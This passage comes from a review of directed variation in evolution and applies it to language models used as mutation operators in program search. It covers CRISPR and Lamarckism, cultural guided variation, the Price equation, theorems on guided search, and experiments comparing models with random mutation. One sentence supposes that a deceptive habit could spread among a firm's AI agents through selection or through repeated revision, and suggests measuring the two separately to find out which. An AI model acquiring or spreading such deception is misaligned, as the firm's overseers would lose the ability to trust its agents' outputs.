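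Li, Majic and Westmann (2026), in *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, count this experiment among the strongest evidence that mutation bias can redirect adaptation. That goes slightly beyond the results, because Sane and colleagues measured the supply of helpful mutations. They did not follow populations as the supply ran out or test which strains adapted fastest. There were also exceptions in the results. Three strains with nearly the same bias had different shares of helpful mutations in one medium. Earlier simulations had predicted an effect from reversing another bias, between mutations that add the letters G and C and mutations that remove them, but the experiment found none.

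If the explanation is right, a language model that revises the same program for a long time should gradually use up the improvements it tends to produce. Switching to a model that tends to produce different ones could then help, even if that model is no better. In the Core War experiment, four different models filled more of the archive than four copies of one model, which fits this idea but does not test it.

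### Change that responds to its cause

The early nineteenth-century naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck thought that organisms acquire useful traits in response to their surroundings and pass them on. Koonin and Wolf (2009), in *Is evolution Darwinian or/and Lamarckian?*, argue that some genetic variation really does work like this. They restate Lamarck's idea as three conditions:

1. Something in the environment causes a heritable change.
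2. The change affects the relevant genes and not others.
3. The change is an adaptation to whatever caused it.

Koonin and Wolf's main example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system. A virus causes the change, the cell inserts a fragment of the virus's DNA at one particular place in its genome, and the cell's descendants resist that virus. Koonin and Wolf use the term "quasi-Lamarckian" for processes that meet only some of the conditions for Lamarckian inheritance, such as the faster mutation of starving bacteria.

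CRISPR is a narrow example because it records one kind of threat in one part of the genome, and the record disappears quickly once the virus is gone. Koonin and Wolf accept that fully Lamarckian processes are hardly the mainstream of genome evolution.

*Just how Lamarckian is CRISPR-Cas immunity* (Koonin and Wolf, 2016) finds that CRISPR is not always Lamarckian. It discusses an experiment on the CRISPR system of *Streptococcus thermophilus*. A cell that stores a piece of its own DNA normally attacks itself and dies, so the experimenters disabled the enzyme that cuts the DNA. Most of the stored fragments then came from the cell's own genome. This system seems to pick up DNA more or less at random, and selection then removes the cells that stored their own DNA. By contrast, one of the CRISPR systems in *E. coli* stores foreign DNA 100 to 1,000 times more often than the cell's own.

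The *E. coli* system does this without recognising the virus as foreign. It takes fragments mainly from places where DNA copying has stalled, and small invaders that copy themselves rapidly have many more of these places. This crude rule is enough to make useful changes far more likely. Koonin and Wolf conclude that there is a continuum between random and directed mutation, and that mechanisms for directing mutation evolved by ordinary selection. Veigl (2019), in *A use/disuse paradigm for CRISPR-Cas systems*, proposes stricter criteria and considers one process truly Lamarckian, in which the system stores new fragments from DNA it is already cutting up.

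A language model that reads an error message and repairs the faulty line meets all three of the 2009 conditions, but Koonin and Wolf might object to the comparison. When a reviewer of the 2009 paper suggested that genetic engineering was close to Lamarckism, they answered that artificial methods would be qualitatively distinct from naturally evolved mechanisms. The distinction matters for the mathematics only if it changes how often helpful variants arise.

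### Change without selection in human culture

Researchers who study cultural evolution face non-random variation more often than geneticists do, because people routinely improve or distort what they learn. In the 1980s Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson adapted the models of population genetics to culture and included a process they called guided variation. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, describe its two parts. People change what they have learned in a consistent direction, for instance by trial and error, and others then learn the changed version without preferring one teacher to another.

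Guided variation works even if the population has no variation. Suppose every potter in a village makes the same pot, with walls that are too thick. Each apprentice learns the current design and then, with experience, closes a tenth of the gap between its thickness and the best thickness. Half the gap will be gone in about seven generations. Choosing between existing designs could not have started this process, because there was only one design. Acerbi and Mesoudi contrast guided variation with content bias, in which people compare the available variants and adopt the one they prefer. Content bias resembles natural selection, and its strength depends on how much variation there is.

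A change can also be consistent without being an improvement. The anthropologist Dan Sperber argued that people mostly reconstruct what they hear instead of copying it, and that their reconstructions tend toward certain forms, which he called cultural attractors. Storytellers change many of the words in Cinderella but tend to keep the pumpkin coach, perhaps because it is easy to remember.

Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues (2021), in *Culture without copying or selection*, call this convergent transformation and compare it to mutation bias. Hawaiian speakers, for example, replace "b" and "f" with "p" when they borrow English words. The new form suits Hawaiian better, but attraction need not improve what it changes. Guided variation, by contrast, usually means learning that brings people closer to a useful result, although some writers use the term more loosely.

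Acerbi and colleagues simulated 100 items scattered over a square. To make each new item, the program picked an old one at random and moved it, usually toward the centre. The population settled into a stable cluster, even though the program did not copy items accurately or favour any of them. A tradition's stability therefore does not by itself show that people are selecting it.

Language models can produce both guided variation and attraction. If a model uses customers' complaints to fix an agent's instructions, the change resembles guided variation. If it makes the instructions wordier at every revision because it tends to write that way, the change is closer to attraction, like the cycles in which mutation chains sometimes became stuck. An outside observer would see a steady trend in both cases.

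### Two sources of change in one equation

The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, separates the change that comes from unequal copying from the change that happens between parent and offspring:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Its terms are as follows:

- z is a variant's value for some trait, such as its score on a test. The bar means an average, so Δz̄ is the change in the population's average score over one generation.
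- w is the number of offspring a variant leaves, and w̄ is the average number.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance between offspring and score. It is positive if high scorers leave more offspring, negative if they leave fewer, and zero if there is no relationship. Dividing it by w̄ gives the selection term.
- Δz is the average difference between a parent's offspring and the parent itself. E(wΔz) averages this over all parents, counting each in proportion to its offspring. Dividing by w̄ gives the transmission term.

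Suppose every program in a population scores 5, and a language model revises each copy, raising its score by 0.2. Some programs may leave three offspring and others none, but the selection term is zero because every program has the same score. Every revision adds 0.2, so the transmission term is 0.2w̄/w̄ = 0.2. The average rises from 5 to 5.2 without any selection.

Usually both terms contribute. If one program scores 4 and leaves one offspring, and another scores 6 and leaves three, the selection term is 0.5. If the model adds 0.2 to each copy, the offspring score 4.2, 6.2, 6.2 and 6.2. Their average is 5.7, which is 0.7 above the parents' average. If the model instead adds 0.4 to the weaker program's copy and nothing to the stronger program's copies, the transmission term is only 0.1, because only one of the four offspring gets the increase.

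Nettle (2020) uses the equation in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* to show that a trend is weak evidence of its cause. He simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five in the previous generation. Songs became simpler in all three of his scenarios.

| What learners do | Selection term | Transmission term |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer simple songs and learn them accurately | Negative | About zero |
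| Choose teachers at random and simplify their songs | About zero | Negative |
| Prefer complex songs but simplify them | Positive | More strongly negative |

In the last scenario, the songs became simpler even though selection favoured complexity. A firm that keeps its most accurate agents could likewise see accuracy fall if the model rewriting their instructions makes each new version less accurate.

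### Which results depend on blind variation

Nettle explains that in genetics the transmission term is usually about zero, because cells copy DNA accurately and mutations arise without regard to function. Biologists can therefore treat a steady trend in a trait as evidence of selection. They can't do this when a language model proposes the variants. If a deceptive habit becomes more common among a firm's agents, the filter may favour it, or the model may keep adding it. The firm could find out by recording each agent's parent and calculating the selection and transmission terms separately.

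However, blind variation does not always make the transmission term zero. When z is a program's score, blind edits usually lower it. In the Java experiments by Brownlee, Callan and colleagues, only about 12% of conventional edits passed the tests. If every program scored 5, every copy had one such edit, and only the copies that failed dropped to 0, the transmission term would be −4.4. Organisms avoid losses on this scale because most of their offspring have few or no harmful mutations. A loop that revises every copy lacks this protection, so part of a language model's advantage is that its edits do less damage.

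Fisher's link between variation and progress also needs qualifying. If the trait z is fitness itself, the selection term equals the variance in fitness divided by mean fitness, so selection can't improve a population whose members are all equally fit. This remains true when variation is directed, but the directed variation can itself improve such a population, as in the example of the programs that all scored 5.

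The drift threshold still applies, but more narrowly. Because w is the number of offspring a variant actually leaves, the first term includes chance as well as selection. The threshold marks when chance is likely to hide a real advantage. It doesn't limit a consistent bias in the transmission term, which can change a population of any size. For example, a model might repeatedly revise a single agent, with no other agents to compare it with. If the revisions are independent and each adds 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, then 100 revisions add 20 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. A firm with a small fleet of agents therefore can't rely on genetic drift to stop a habit that the model adds every time.

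Directed variation changes the theory's inputs but not its formulas for the fate of an existing variant, provided that offspring inherit the variant intact. One of those inputs is the assumption that selection is the only source of direction, and the results that depend on that assumption fail.

The Price equation can't determine how much of an improvement to credit to the proposer, because that depends on what counts as a member of the population. Suppose a language model drafts two revisions of a program that scores 5. The drafts score 5 and 5.4, and the model discards the worse one. If only the draft it keeps counts, the whole gain of 0.4 comes from transmission. If both drafts count, 0.2 comes from transmission and 0.2 from selection between them.

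The equation also cannot predict the next generation. It is true by definition for any parents and offspring, and researchers need the offspring's scores to calculate the transmission term. A model that has added 0.2 in each of ten generations may do so again, or it may have run out of improvements. To predict which, researchers need a separate account of how the model's revisions depend on the program it is given and on the information it has about the test.

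## What has been proved about search with guided proposals

Theorists have calculated how many proposals several simplified searches need. The results show how much guidance can speed up a search and how much variety the search may have to keep.

A standard test problem provides a baseline for blind variation. The search starts from a random string of n zeros and ones, and the score is the number of ones before the first zero, so only a change to that zero can raise the score. If each proposal flips one symbol at random and the search keeps the result unless the score falls, reaching all ones takes about 0.5n² proposals, or 5,000 for a string of 100 (*On the Runtime Analysis of Reinforcement Learning Hyper-Heuristics*, 2026). The best possible method that makes each proposal by changing a single earlier string and treats all positions alike still needs about 0.39n², or 3,900.

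A proposer that knows the rule can flip the first zero every time. It needs only about 50 proposals, because about half of the 100 symbols are already ones. Guidance makes this search about 100 times faster. That speedup is far smaller than in the valley-crossing example because every correct step here raises the score.

### Generating, mutating and recombining

Brandenberger, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *Mathematical Perspective on Genetic Algorithms with Optimization Guided Operators*, give a general model of search with a guided proposer. A policy, meaning a rule for choosing the next step, has a budget of n queries. Each query produces one candidate in one of three ways:

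- Generation writes a candidate from scratch.
- Mutation revises one earlier candidate.
- Recombination combines two or more earlier candidates.

Each query in a program-evolution loop is a call to a language model. These calls are expensive, so the loops often keep only dozens or low hundreds of candidates, whereas older genetic algorithms ran millions of evaluations that each took little compute. Dividing the query budget well is therefore important.

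A hidden objective gives every candidate a score. V_n is the highest expected score that any policy can achieve with its best candidate in n queries. The policy can submit only candidates it has reached through the three operations.

### Three rates of improvement

In the simplest version of the model, a candidate is a number, which is also its score. The policy receives every score without error. Z stands for a new random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

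| Operation | Score of the new candidate |
|---|---|
| Generation | Z |
| Mutation of x | kx + σ_M Z |
| Recombination of x and y | λ₁x + λ₂y + σ_R Z |

The parameters have the following meanings:

- k is the share of the parent's score that a mutation keeps on average. If k = 0.9, revisions of a candidate that scores 10 average 9.
- λ₁ and λ₂ are the shares that recombination keeps from each of two parents. Both are 0.5 if it takes a plain average.
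- σ_M and σ_R measure how widely the results of mutation and recombination vary.

The rate of improvement depends on a single number:

α = min{1, (1 − k)/σ_M, (1 − λ₁ − λ₂)/σ_R}

Brandenberger and colleagues prove that there are three cases:

- If α > 0, V_n = (1 + o(1)) × √(2 log n)/α. The logarithm is natural, and o(1) is an error that vanishes as n grows.
- If α = 0, V_n grows in proportion to n.
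- If α < 0, V_n grows exponentially with n.

The first case applies when both mutation and recombination pull scores back toward zero, the average for fresh candidates. If neither does better than starting afresh, α = 1, and the formula gives about 3.7 for 1,000 queries. The formula is accurate only for very large n, and the true average for the best of 1,000 fresh candidates is about 3.2. Doubling the formula's value to 7.4 would take a trillion queries.

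Mutation can raise this limit but not remove it. A candidate with score x loses (1 − k)x on average when it mutates, while the best of n mutations gains about σ_M√(2 log n). Progress nearly stops when the loss equals the gain, at a score of about √(2 log n) × σ_M/(1 − k).

If k = 1, there is no loss to offset. The policy can make two mutants of a candidate and keep the better one, which gains 0.56σ_M on average regardless of the current score. If k is above 1, the gains grow with the score.

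The next table gives approximate scores for a search that starts at zero and makes 1,000 mutations with σ_M = 0.2, keeping each one only if it scores higher than its parent.

| Share kept, k | α | Growth in the long run | Score after 1,000 mutations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | √(log n) | 5 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | √(log n) | 25 |
| 1 | 0 | Linear | 80 |
| 1.01 | −0.05 | Exponential | tens of thousands |

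For k = 0.99, the formula gives 74, about three times the value reached with 1,000 mutations. The theorem describes very long runs, and in runs of realistic length the change from the first case to the second is gradual.

This theorem gives some support to people who expect planning to win, since a better proposer can change the kind of growth as well as its speed. But the theorem has no term for what the proposer knows. When k = 1, a mutation is as likely to lower the score as to raise it, so it could be entirely blind, and the search still improves linearly by keeping the mutations that happen to raise the score. Brandenberger and colleagues contrast guided operators with averaging ones, yet a plain average of two parents has λ₁ + λ₂ = 1, which also gives linear growth.

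In the theorem, the advantage comes from keeping the parent's score. Most blind edits to software break the program, so k is low. If a language model's revisions usually preserve what already works, k is close to 1, and the theorem gives a reason to expect a large advantage. Experiments are needed to determine whether the revisions do preserve it.

### Ceilings, fading guidance and noisy scores

The theorem assumes that scores have no upper limit. An agent's pass rate can't exceed 100%, so it can't keep growing linearly or exponentially. At best, the theorem describes the period before this limit affects growth.

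It also assumes that k and σ_M stay the same as the score rises, although improvements usually get harder to find. If k = 1 but the spread of the mutations shrinks in proportion to 1/x once the score x passes 1, the search in the table reaches a score of about 13 after 1,000 mutations instead of 80, and the score grows with the square root of n. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) finds that the language models that do best in evolutionary search act as local refiners, making improvements close to existing solutions. That suggests a k near 1 and a small σ_M, but one solution can presumably be refined only so far. The paper adds that this behaviour does not come from the base model alone, so the same model could have different values of k and σ_M in different systems.

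The other favourable assumption is that scores are exact. If the search measures parent and child afresh each time, with a standard error of 1 for each, the average gain per mutation at k = 1 falls from 0.08 to about 0.011. After 1,000 mutations, the score is about 11 instead of 80. The score still grows linearly, but much more slowly, which agrees with the view that a better proposer does not remove the limits of a noisy filter.

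### What forgetting costs

Brandenberger and colleagues use a puzzle about a hidden string of n zeros and ones to prove that a search can need variety. Each generated candidate is a clue that consists of a random set of positions and their parity, meaning whether they contain an odd or even number of ones.

Recombining two clues gives another true clue. If positions 1 and 2 contain an odd number of ones and positions 2 and 3 contain an even number, then positions 1 and 3 contain an odd number, because position 2 cancels out. The search succeeds when it produces the clue that lists exactly the positions where the hidden string has ones, and all other clues score zero.

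The policy can keep a pool of at most w clues and discards everything else. It needs Θ(w + 2^(n−w)) queries to succeed with probability at least two thirds. Θ means the number of queries lies between two constant multiples of this expression. For a string of 40 symbols, the expression gives the following values.

| Clues the policy can keep, w | Order of queries needed |
|---|---|
| 40 | 40 |
| 35 | 70 |
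| 30 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 1 million |
| 10 | 1 billion |

Forgetting hinders the search because recombination adds no new information. A pool of w clues can produce at most 2^w of the 2^n possible sets of positions. The search reaches the target only when a new clue, combined with stored ones, produces it. With n = 40 and w = 20, each new clue has at most about a one in a million chance of doing this. A policy with a full pool has to discard an old clue to store a new one, so its chance never improves. A policy that holds 40 independent clues can work out the hidden string and produce the target directly.

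The clues also have to be independent. If a policy generates 20 clues and fills the rest of a 40-candidate pool with combinations of them, it has no more reach than with the 20 alone. This supports designers who keep archives of varied programs. It also shows how a filter that keeps only high scorers can fail, since all clues except the target score zero and the filter can't use scores to choose which ones to keep.

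The theorem is weaker support for the claim that language models' proposals are too alike, because its generator is perfectly varied and only the pool is limited, whereas the similarity studies concern the generator. A repetitive generator would do worse in this puzzle. If all its clues were combinations of the same 20, the chance that it could reach a random target at all would be about one in a million, and neither a larger pool nor more queries would help.

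Another objection is that a language model could work out the answer and write it down without building it from stored candidates. Brandenberger and colleagues partly address this with a bound on total memory, based on a 2018 theorem by Ran Raz about learners that are free to write down their answer. For a string of n symbols, a learner with at most n²/40 bits of memory has an exponentially small chance of success, even after exponentially many queries. But for 1,000 symbols that limit is only 25,000 bits, or about three kilobytes. A real program-evolution loop is much more likely to lose variety because it discards candidates than because it runs out of memory.

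Dividing the population into islands doesn't avoid the requirement. Even if each island collects clues about only one half of the hidden string, it still has to keep a number of independent clues proportional to n.

### A problem that needs all three operations

Brandenberger and colleagues also construct a problem in which generation, mutation and recombination are all necessary. Candidates are points in a square with sides of length 1, and three whole numbers, G, R and M, set the difficulty:

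- Generation almost always gives the bottom left corner. It gives the bottom right corner once in 2G tries.
- Recombination gives the point on the bottom edge that is horizontally halfway between two parents.
- Mutation moves a point straight up by 1/(2M).

The best point is halfway up the square, 2^(−R) from the left edge, and the score drops extremely steeply on either side of it. A policy can generate until it has both corners, halve the distance from the left edge R times, and then climb with M mutations. With 10G generations, this policy succeeds more than 99% of the time.

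Under the theorem, any policy that reaches 90% of the best value possible on that budget must, with probability at least one half, use at least G/100 generations, R/100 recombinations and M/100 mutations. If G, R and M are all 1,000, the successful policy uses 12,000 queries, but the proved minimum is only ten of each operation.

This theorem counts against the idea that a good enough mutation operator always makes the other operations redundant. However, the problem is artificial, because mutation can never move a point sideways. A planner that was given the location of the best point and could write any candidate would need only one query. The theorem doesn't show how many real problems resemble this one.

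### Recombination and improbable outputs

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search*, argue that recombination can reach outputs that ordinary sampling and tree search almost never reach. (Tree search extends several partial outputs and continues the promising ones.) They presented this as a theorem in an earlier version of the paper. In the current version, they call it a motivation and say in the appendix that the argument "is not a formal theory".

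The argument uses surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to an output. Long outputs sampled from one model nearly all have about the same surprisal per token (a word or part of a word), much as long runs of coin tosses nearly all have about half heads. Xu and colleagues call the set of outputs in this narrow range a shell. For outputs of T tokens, the shell contains all those whose total surprisal is within εT of the average, where ε sets the width.

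Recombination cuts several independent outputs at the same m positions and joins segments from different ones. Each segment continues a text that the model wrote elsewhere, so it fits its new neighbours less well. If each token carries at least ρ units of information about the next, m joins raise the expected surprisal by at least mρ. The guarantee that some recombined outputs leave the shell applies when

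mρ > εT + log 2

The number of joins therefore has to grow with the length of the output. With T = 1,000, ε = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, it takes at least 402 joins, or one every two or three tokens, so a single splice in the middle is far from enough.

The other conditions are demanding too. The width ε must exceed the model's greatest uncertainty about the next token after any prefix. A single even choice between two words raises that uncertainty to about 0.69, which rules out a width of 0.2. The derivation also covers only outputs that the model samples from start to finish, so a tree search that always kept the less likely of two sampled continuations could leave the shell without any recombination.

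Xu and colleagues also measured the effect using a small Llama model's 4,000 solutions to mathematics problems. They defined the shell as the middle 80% of surprisal per token, so about 10% of ordinary samples lie above it. When the model extended a partial solution, 10.2% of the results were above the shell. The share was 33.0% when the researchers spliced two solutions directly and 27.3% when they asked the model to rewrite one solution using part of another. Recombination produced unusual outputs more often than extension did, even though the formal guarantee probably doesn't cover so few joins.

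In the dispute about diversity, this means recombining a model's outputs can give a search some variety that repeated sampling rarely does. It doesn't show that the variety is useful, since random typing errors would also raise surprisal, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a surprising candidate need not be correct.

The method identifies useful candidates by dividing a task into sub-goals that a program can check. The earlier version of the paper calculated how much this could reduce the number of candidates needed if the sub-goals are independent. Suppose a task has five sub-goals, and each candidate has a 10% chance of meeting each one. On average, only one candidate in 100,000 meets all five, but about 44 candidates have a 95% chance of meeting all five between them. The calculation leaves out recombination, which then has to join the successful parts without breaking them.

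*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) proves that some tasks are intractable without a way to check partial outputs. Some tasks of writing D binary symbols under a simple constraint need at least 2^(D−1) queries on average, or about a million for 21 symbols, because a query reveals nothing unless it exactly matches one particular string.

Sub-goals can help a search cross a fitness valley, but only if someone can tell in advance which parts will be useful together. Xu and colleagues have the language model itself write the sub-goals, and they note that very weak models have limited ability to do this.

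## What experiments with language models as mutation operators show

Experiments have to measure how much of a parent's score a language model's revision keeps, because the theorems on guided search don't determine it. They also have to measure how much of a search's progress comes from the proposer and how much from selection. A full run combines the two with a particular test, a budget and any hints in the prompt. Gurkan and colleagues isolated the proposer by leaving selection out of their mutation chains. Other researchers have kept the search running and replaced one part of it, using random mutation instead of the language model, a different language model, or random choice instead of selection of high scorers.

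### Repairing five bugs at once

In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) made an early comparison between a language model and random mutation. They added up to five bugs to a short Python function that checks whether four bits contain an odd number of ones. The first four bugs each misnamed a variable, and the fifth changed a 2 to a 3. A mutation succeeded only if it repaired every bug in one step.

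The success rate of random mutation fell exponentially as the number of bugs increased, and none of 100,000 attempts fixed all five. The language model, which had only 300 million parameters and was trained on programmers' edits from the code-sharing site GitHub, could fix all five in one step. Its success rate held steady as the number of misnamed variables rose from one to four, and dropped only with the fifth bug, which was of a different kind.

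This is direct evidence that a language model can make several interdependent changes at once, as the planning argument requires. But the correct variable names appeared at the top of the function, so the model had all the information it needed. The test also has no fitness valley. A function with three bugs left fails just as one with five does, so partial fixes are neutral rather than harmful.

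In their main experiment, Lehman and colleagues evolved programs that build two-dimensional walking robots. Starting from simple hand-written designs, the search produced hundreds of thousands of working programs in a domain absent from the model's training data. The instructions to the model were generic, such as "Small change to make_walker function", and included no information about how well the parent robot walked. At first, therefore, the model's edits were directed only toward working code, and improvements in walking had to come from selection.

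FunSearch (2024) used the same kind of loop in mathematics, and AlphaEvolve (2025) extended it to low-level code for computer chips. AlphaEvolve also lowered the best known bound in the uncertainty inequality problem from 0.3523 to 0.3521. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) reached the same 0.3521 with three simpler or smaller systems, each on a budget of $20. They note that a valuable discovery is not necessarily evidence that the search method behind it was good.

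### Random mutation in place of the model

*Large Language Model is Secretly a Protein Sequence Optimizer* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) contains the cleanest recent test of replacing random mutation with a language model. Wang and colleagues evolved protein sequences in two ways, using the same starting pools and settings. In one, a program mutated and recombined sequences at random. In the other, a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, read two sequences and proposed a new one. Each search ran for four or eight rounds. The table gives the best score with 96 candidates per round, averaged over three runs. Scores are comparable only within a row because the proteins have different scales.

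| Protein | Random changes | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| GB1 | 5.72 | 4.80 |
| TrpB | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Synthetic landscape | 1.85 | 2.83 |
| AAV | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| GFP | 0.50 | 0.97 |

Random changes did better than the model's on GB1 and nearly as well on TrpB. Wang and colleagues explain that on these two landscapes, a change that helps by itself usually belongs in the best sequence too, so selection can collect good changes one at a time. The model did clearly better on the other three, where the effect of a change depends more on the rest of the sequence. The planning argument predicts this pattern, but the experiments on GB1 and TrpB also allowed changes at only four positions and ran for fewer rounds.

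Bigger steps may explain some of the model's advantage, but not all of it. On the synthetic landscape, random changes never moved more than five positions from the natural protein in eight rounds. Wang and colleagues limited how many positions either method could change per round, and the model still did better, even with a limit of one. At that limit it can't make two matching changes together, so this part of its advantage must have come from better single changes and is unrelated to fitness valleys.

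Another possible explanation, at least for GFP, is that the model largely restored a sequence from its training data. Biologists have studied this fluorescent protein for decades, the search began with low-scoring variants, and the model's best result (0.97) was only slightly above the natural protein (0.94). This can't explain the AAV result, where the model reached 0.76 and the natural protein scores 0.56. However, a trained predictor supplied the scores for both proteins, and such predictors can be unreliable for unfamiliar sequences.

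A smaller test in *EvoMO-SR* (2026) supports the same conclusion. The system searches for equations that fit data, and it got more accurate results with a language model than by replacing parts of the equation at random. The test covered two datasets, with five runs on each.

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with conventional methods on eight research projects, and the results varied widely. The models found equations more accurately than a widely used search program. On the all-to-all Ising model, a physics problem in which every particle interacts with every other, only one model, DeepSeek-R1, beat an evolutionary algorithm. The models failed to beat traditional software at planning how to synthesise molecules because they often proposed invalid molecules or reactions. These comparisons are between whole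 systems, so they are weaker evidence about mutation alone.

In another of the projects, three models each found the best of 1.37 million metal compounds within 100 proposals, although all the models did poorly on questions about the properties of such compounds. A random set of 100 would include the best compound about once in 14,000 tries. Song and colleagues conclude that recognising which direction leads to improvement can matter more than exact knowledge. The models got results back after each round, so they could learn what scored well.

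### Controlling the size of a change

In *ELMER* (2027, released August 2026), Siper, Khalifa and Togelius trained a model to control how much each mutation changes a program's behaviour. The programs were rules for trading futures contracts. In the main system, the model Qwen3-8B revised a plain-English description of a rule and then translated it into code, which a simulator ran on past prices. The score was the Sharpe ratio, or average return relative to its variability.

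The experiment consisted of 252 searches of 1,000 evaluations each. The seven mutation sources had 36 searches apiece, with four repeats for each combination of three search algorithms and three assets. The table shows six of the sources. Its first score column gives the best score so far, averaged over the whole search, so searches that find good rules early score higher.

| Source of mutations | Average during search | Final score | Score on later data |
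|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed random edits to code | 0.57 | 1.19 | 0.35 |
| Model without extra training | −0.11 | −0.18 | −0.22 |
| Model trained on the task | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.16 |
| Model trained on measured step sizes | 0.53 | 1.12 | 0.48 |
| The same with preference training | 0.75 | 1.44 | 0.45 |
| Preference-trained model that edits code directly | 0.69 | 1.29 | 0.30 |

Without extra training, the model did far worse than random edits. Training on the task brought its performance close to theirs, but only the preference-trained versions found good rules faster than random edits did. The model has eight billion parameters, which is small by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger one might need less training to work in an unfamiliar programming language. Still, the result shows that a language model is not automatically a better source of variation than chance.

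Siper and colleagues created training data by applying random edits to good programs, keeping the edits that made them worse, and reversing the sequence. Each reversed step led from a worse program to a better one, so the model could learn from examples of improvement. Blind variation and selection thus helped produce a model that proposed directed edits before the evolutionary search began.

They measured the size of a mutation by the share of time steps at which parent and child gave different trading signals. For preference training, they showed the model pairs of children from one parent and trained it to prefer the child whose change in behaviour was closer to the requested size. After this training, the correlation between requested and actual size was 0.82, compared with 0.31 before. It was 0.02 for a model that had seen the words "low", "medium" and "high" without measured changes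 to go with them. Edits changed only a number in the rule 86% of the time when the request was "low" and less than 1% of the time when it was "high".

Among edits that altered the same share of the signals, up to a quarter, revisions in English preserved more of the parent's fitness than random code edits did, and generally more than the model's own code edits. Across all mutations that ran, 9% of the English revisions lowered the score by more than one point, compared with 14% of random edits. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring k, the share of a parent's score that a mutation keeps in the theorem by Brandenberger and colleagues. The result supports the claim that a trained model's mutations keep more of the score than random ones do, though the difference is much smaller than the theorem's most dramatic cases would need.

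Most of the improvement disappeared on later data. The best system's average score fell from 1.44 on the data used for selection to 0.45 on later data, and the score for random edits fell from 1.19 to 0.35. Market changes could explain the drop, but noisy selection would also produce one, because some rules score well by luck. Preference training made the search faster without raising the average score on later data.

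### Fifteen models on eight tasks

*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* compares language models with one another instead of with random mutation. The researchers ran 15 models through the same evolutionary loop on eight tasks, two each in route planning, prompt writing, equation search and bin packing. The loop drew parents from the top 20% of the population, favoring those with higher scores, and showed the model the parents and their scores. Each model ran twice on each task, for 30 generations per run, and all models began a task with the same population.

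Averaged over all the tasks, models that scored higher without any search (zero-shot) usually scored higher after it too, but there were clear exceptions. Mistral-24B averaged 43 out of 100 without search and 82 after it, the highest final score. GPT-4o started at 53 and ended at 77. DeepSeek-V3 was ahead after the first generation but finished behind several others.

The researchers then looked for features of the search that could explain these differences. The table shows how much of the variation in final results each set of measurements explained across individual model-task pairs. Zero-shot ability predicted final results less well across these pairs than it did in the averages.

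| Measurements | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Average novelty of proposals | 0.1% |
| Zero-shot ability | 10% |
| Breakthrough rate | 20% |
| Zero-shot ability and breakthrough rate | 25% |
| Zero-shot ability and distance from parent | 20% |
| Zero-shot ability, distance from parent and refinement rate | 37% |

A breakthrough is any improvement on the best score so far, however small. Successful searches made frequent small improvements, while weaker ones made occasional large jumps and then stalled. Models whose children were further from their parents tended to end with lower scores, but this relationship almost disappeared once the analysis included the refinement rate, which is the share of valid children that beat their parents. Large steps apparently did badly because they seldom improved on the parent.

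A search that keeps beating its best score will usually end with a high one, so breakthroughs are partly a measure of success itself. The study therefore describes good searches more than it explains them. Even the fullest set of measurements left 63% of the variation unexplained.

Unusual proposals made a breakthrough more likely when the population was concentrated in one region of possible solutions, but mostly did not help when it was spread out. This complicates the argument that model proposals are too alike, because some of the similarity may be a sign of successful local search. However, 30 generations is a short run, and similarity between proposals matters most in long runs.

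The researchers also tested the effect of refinement experimentally, by pairing models with similar zero-shot ability but different refinement rates and having the weaker refiner write some of the children. As the weaker refiner's share grew, final scores fell steeply on route planning and bin packing, and less consistently on prompt writing. In the Core War experiment, however, mixing four models filled more of the archive. The two results are compatible if a second model adds variety but lowers the average quality of proposals. As the researchers acknowledge, swapping models changes more than the refinement rate, so differences in that rate may not explain the whole effect.

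A local revision can make two matching edits at once and stay very close to its parent, so a local refiner may still cross narrow fitness valleys. The study has no random-mutation arm and no count of the interdependent changes in each revision. Most of its models date from 2024.

### Taking selection away

Gideoni and colleagues tested a search that keeps inheritance but drops selection by score. A language model writes a set of programs, then writes another set after reading a random sample of the earlier programs that ran successfully. The search still discards broken programs and reports the best one at the end, but a high score gives a program no advantage as a parent. They compared this method with ShinkaEvolve, a full evolutionary system, on nine mathematical problems with a budget of $20 per problem. This search matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine, and independent sampling,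 which has no inheritance, did so on four.

In terms of the Price equation, most of the progress in such a search has to come from transmission, since high scorers have no more offspring than low scorers. Zhang and colleagues found a different balance when they evolved the weights of language models using blind mutation. Replacing selection by fitness with random selection lowered performance by about 15% on average, while removing mutation lowered it by about 5%. The tasks and systems are too different for a direct comparison, but theory would predict this contrast, because blind changes depend more on selection for their direction than changes already aimed at the goal.

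Inheritance can help even when selection doesn't. In ten machine-learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, a method that read earlier programs matched or beat a specialised evolutionary system in six, while independent sampling did so in only two. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports a similar benefit when GPT-5 was used to improve the training of a small language model. A search that built on earlier results overtook independent sampling after the first round of 80 ideas. The two methods used the same number of samples, but not necessarily the same amount of computing.

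In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) replayed 600 runs of three evolutionary methods on five tasks, all with GPT-5 mini. One evolutionary proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, because the prompt includes the parent and part of the archive, while a fresh sample used 4,000 to 6,000. The same number of tokens therefore produces almost six times as many fresh samples as evolutionary proposals.

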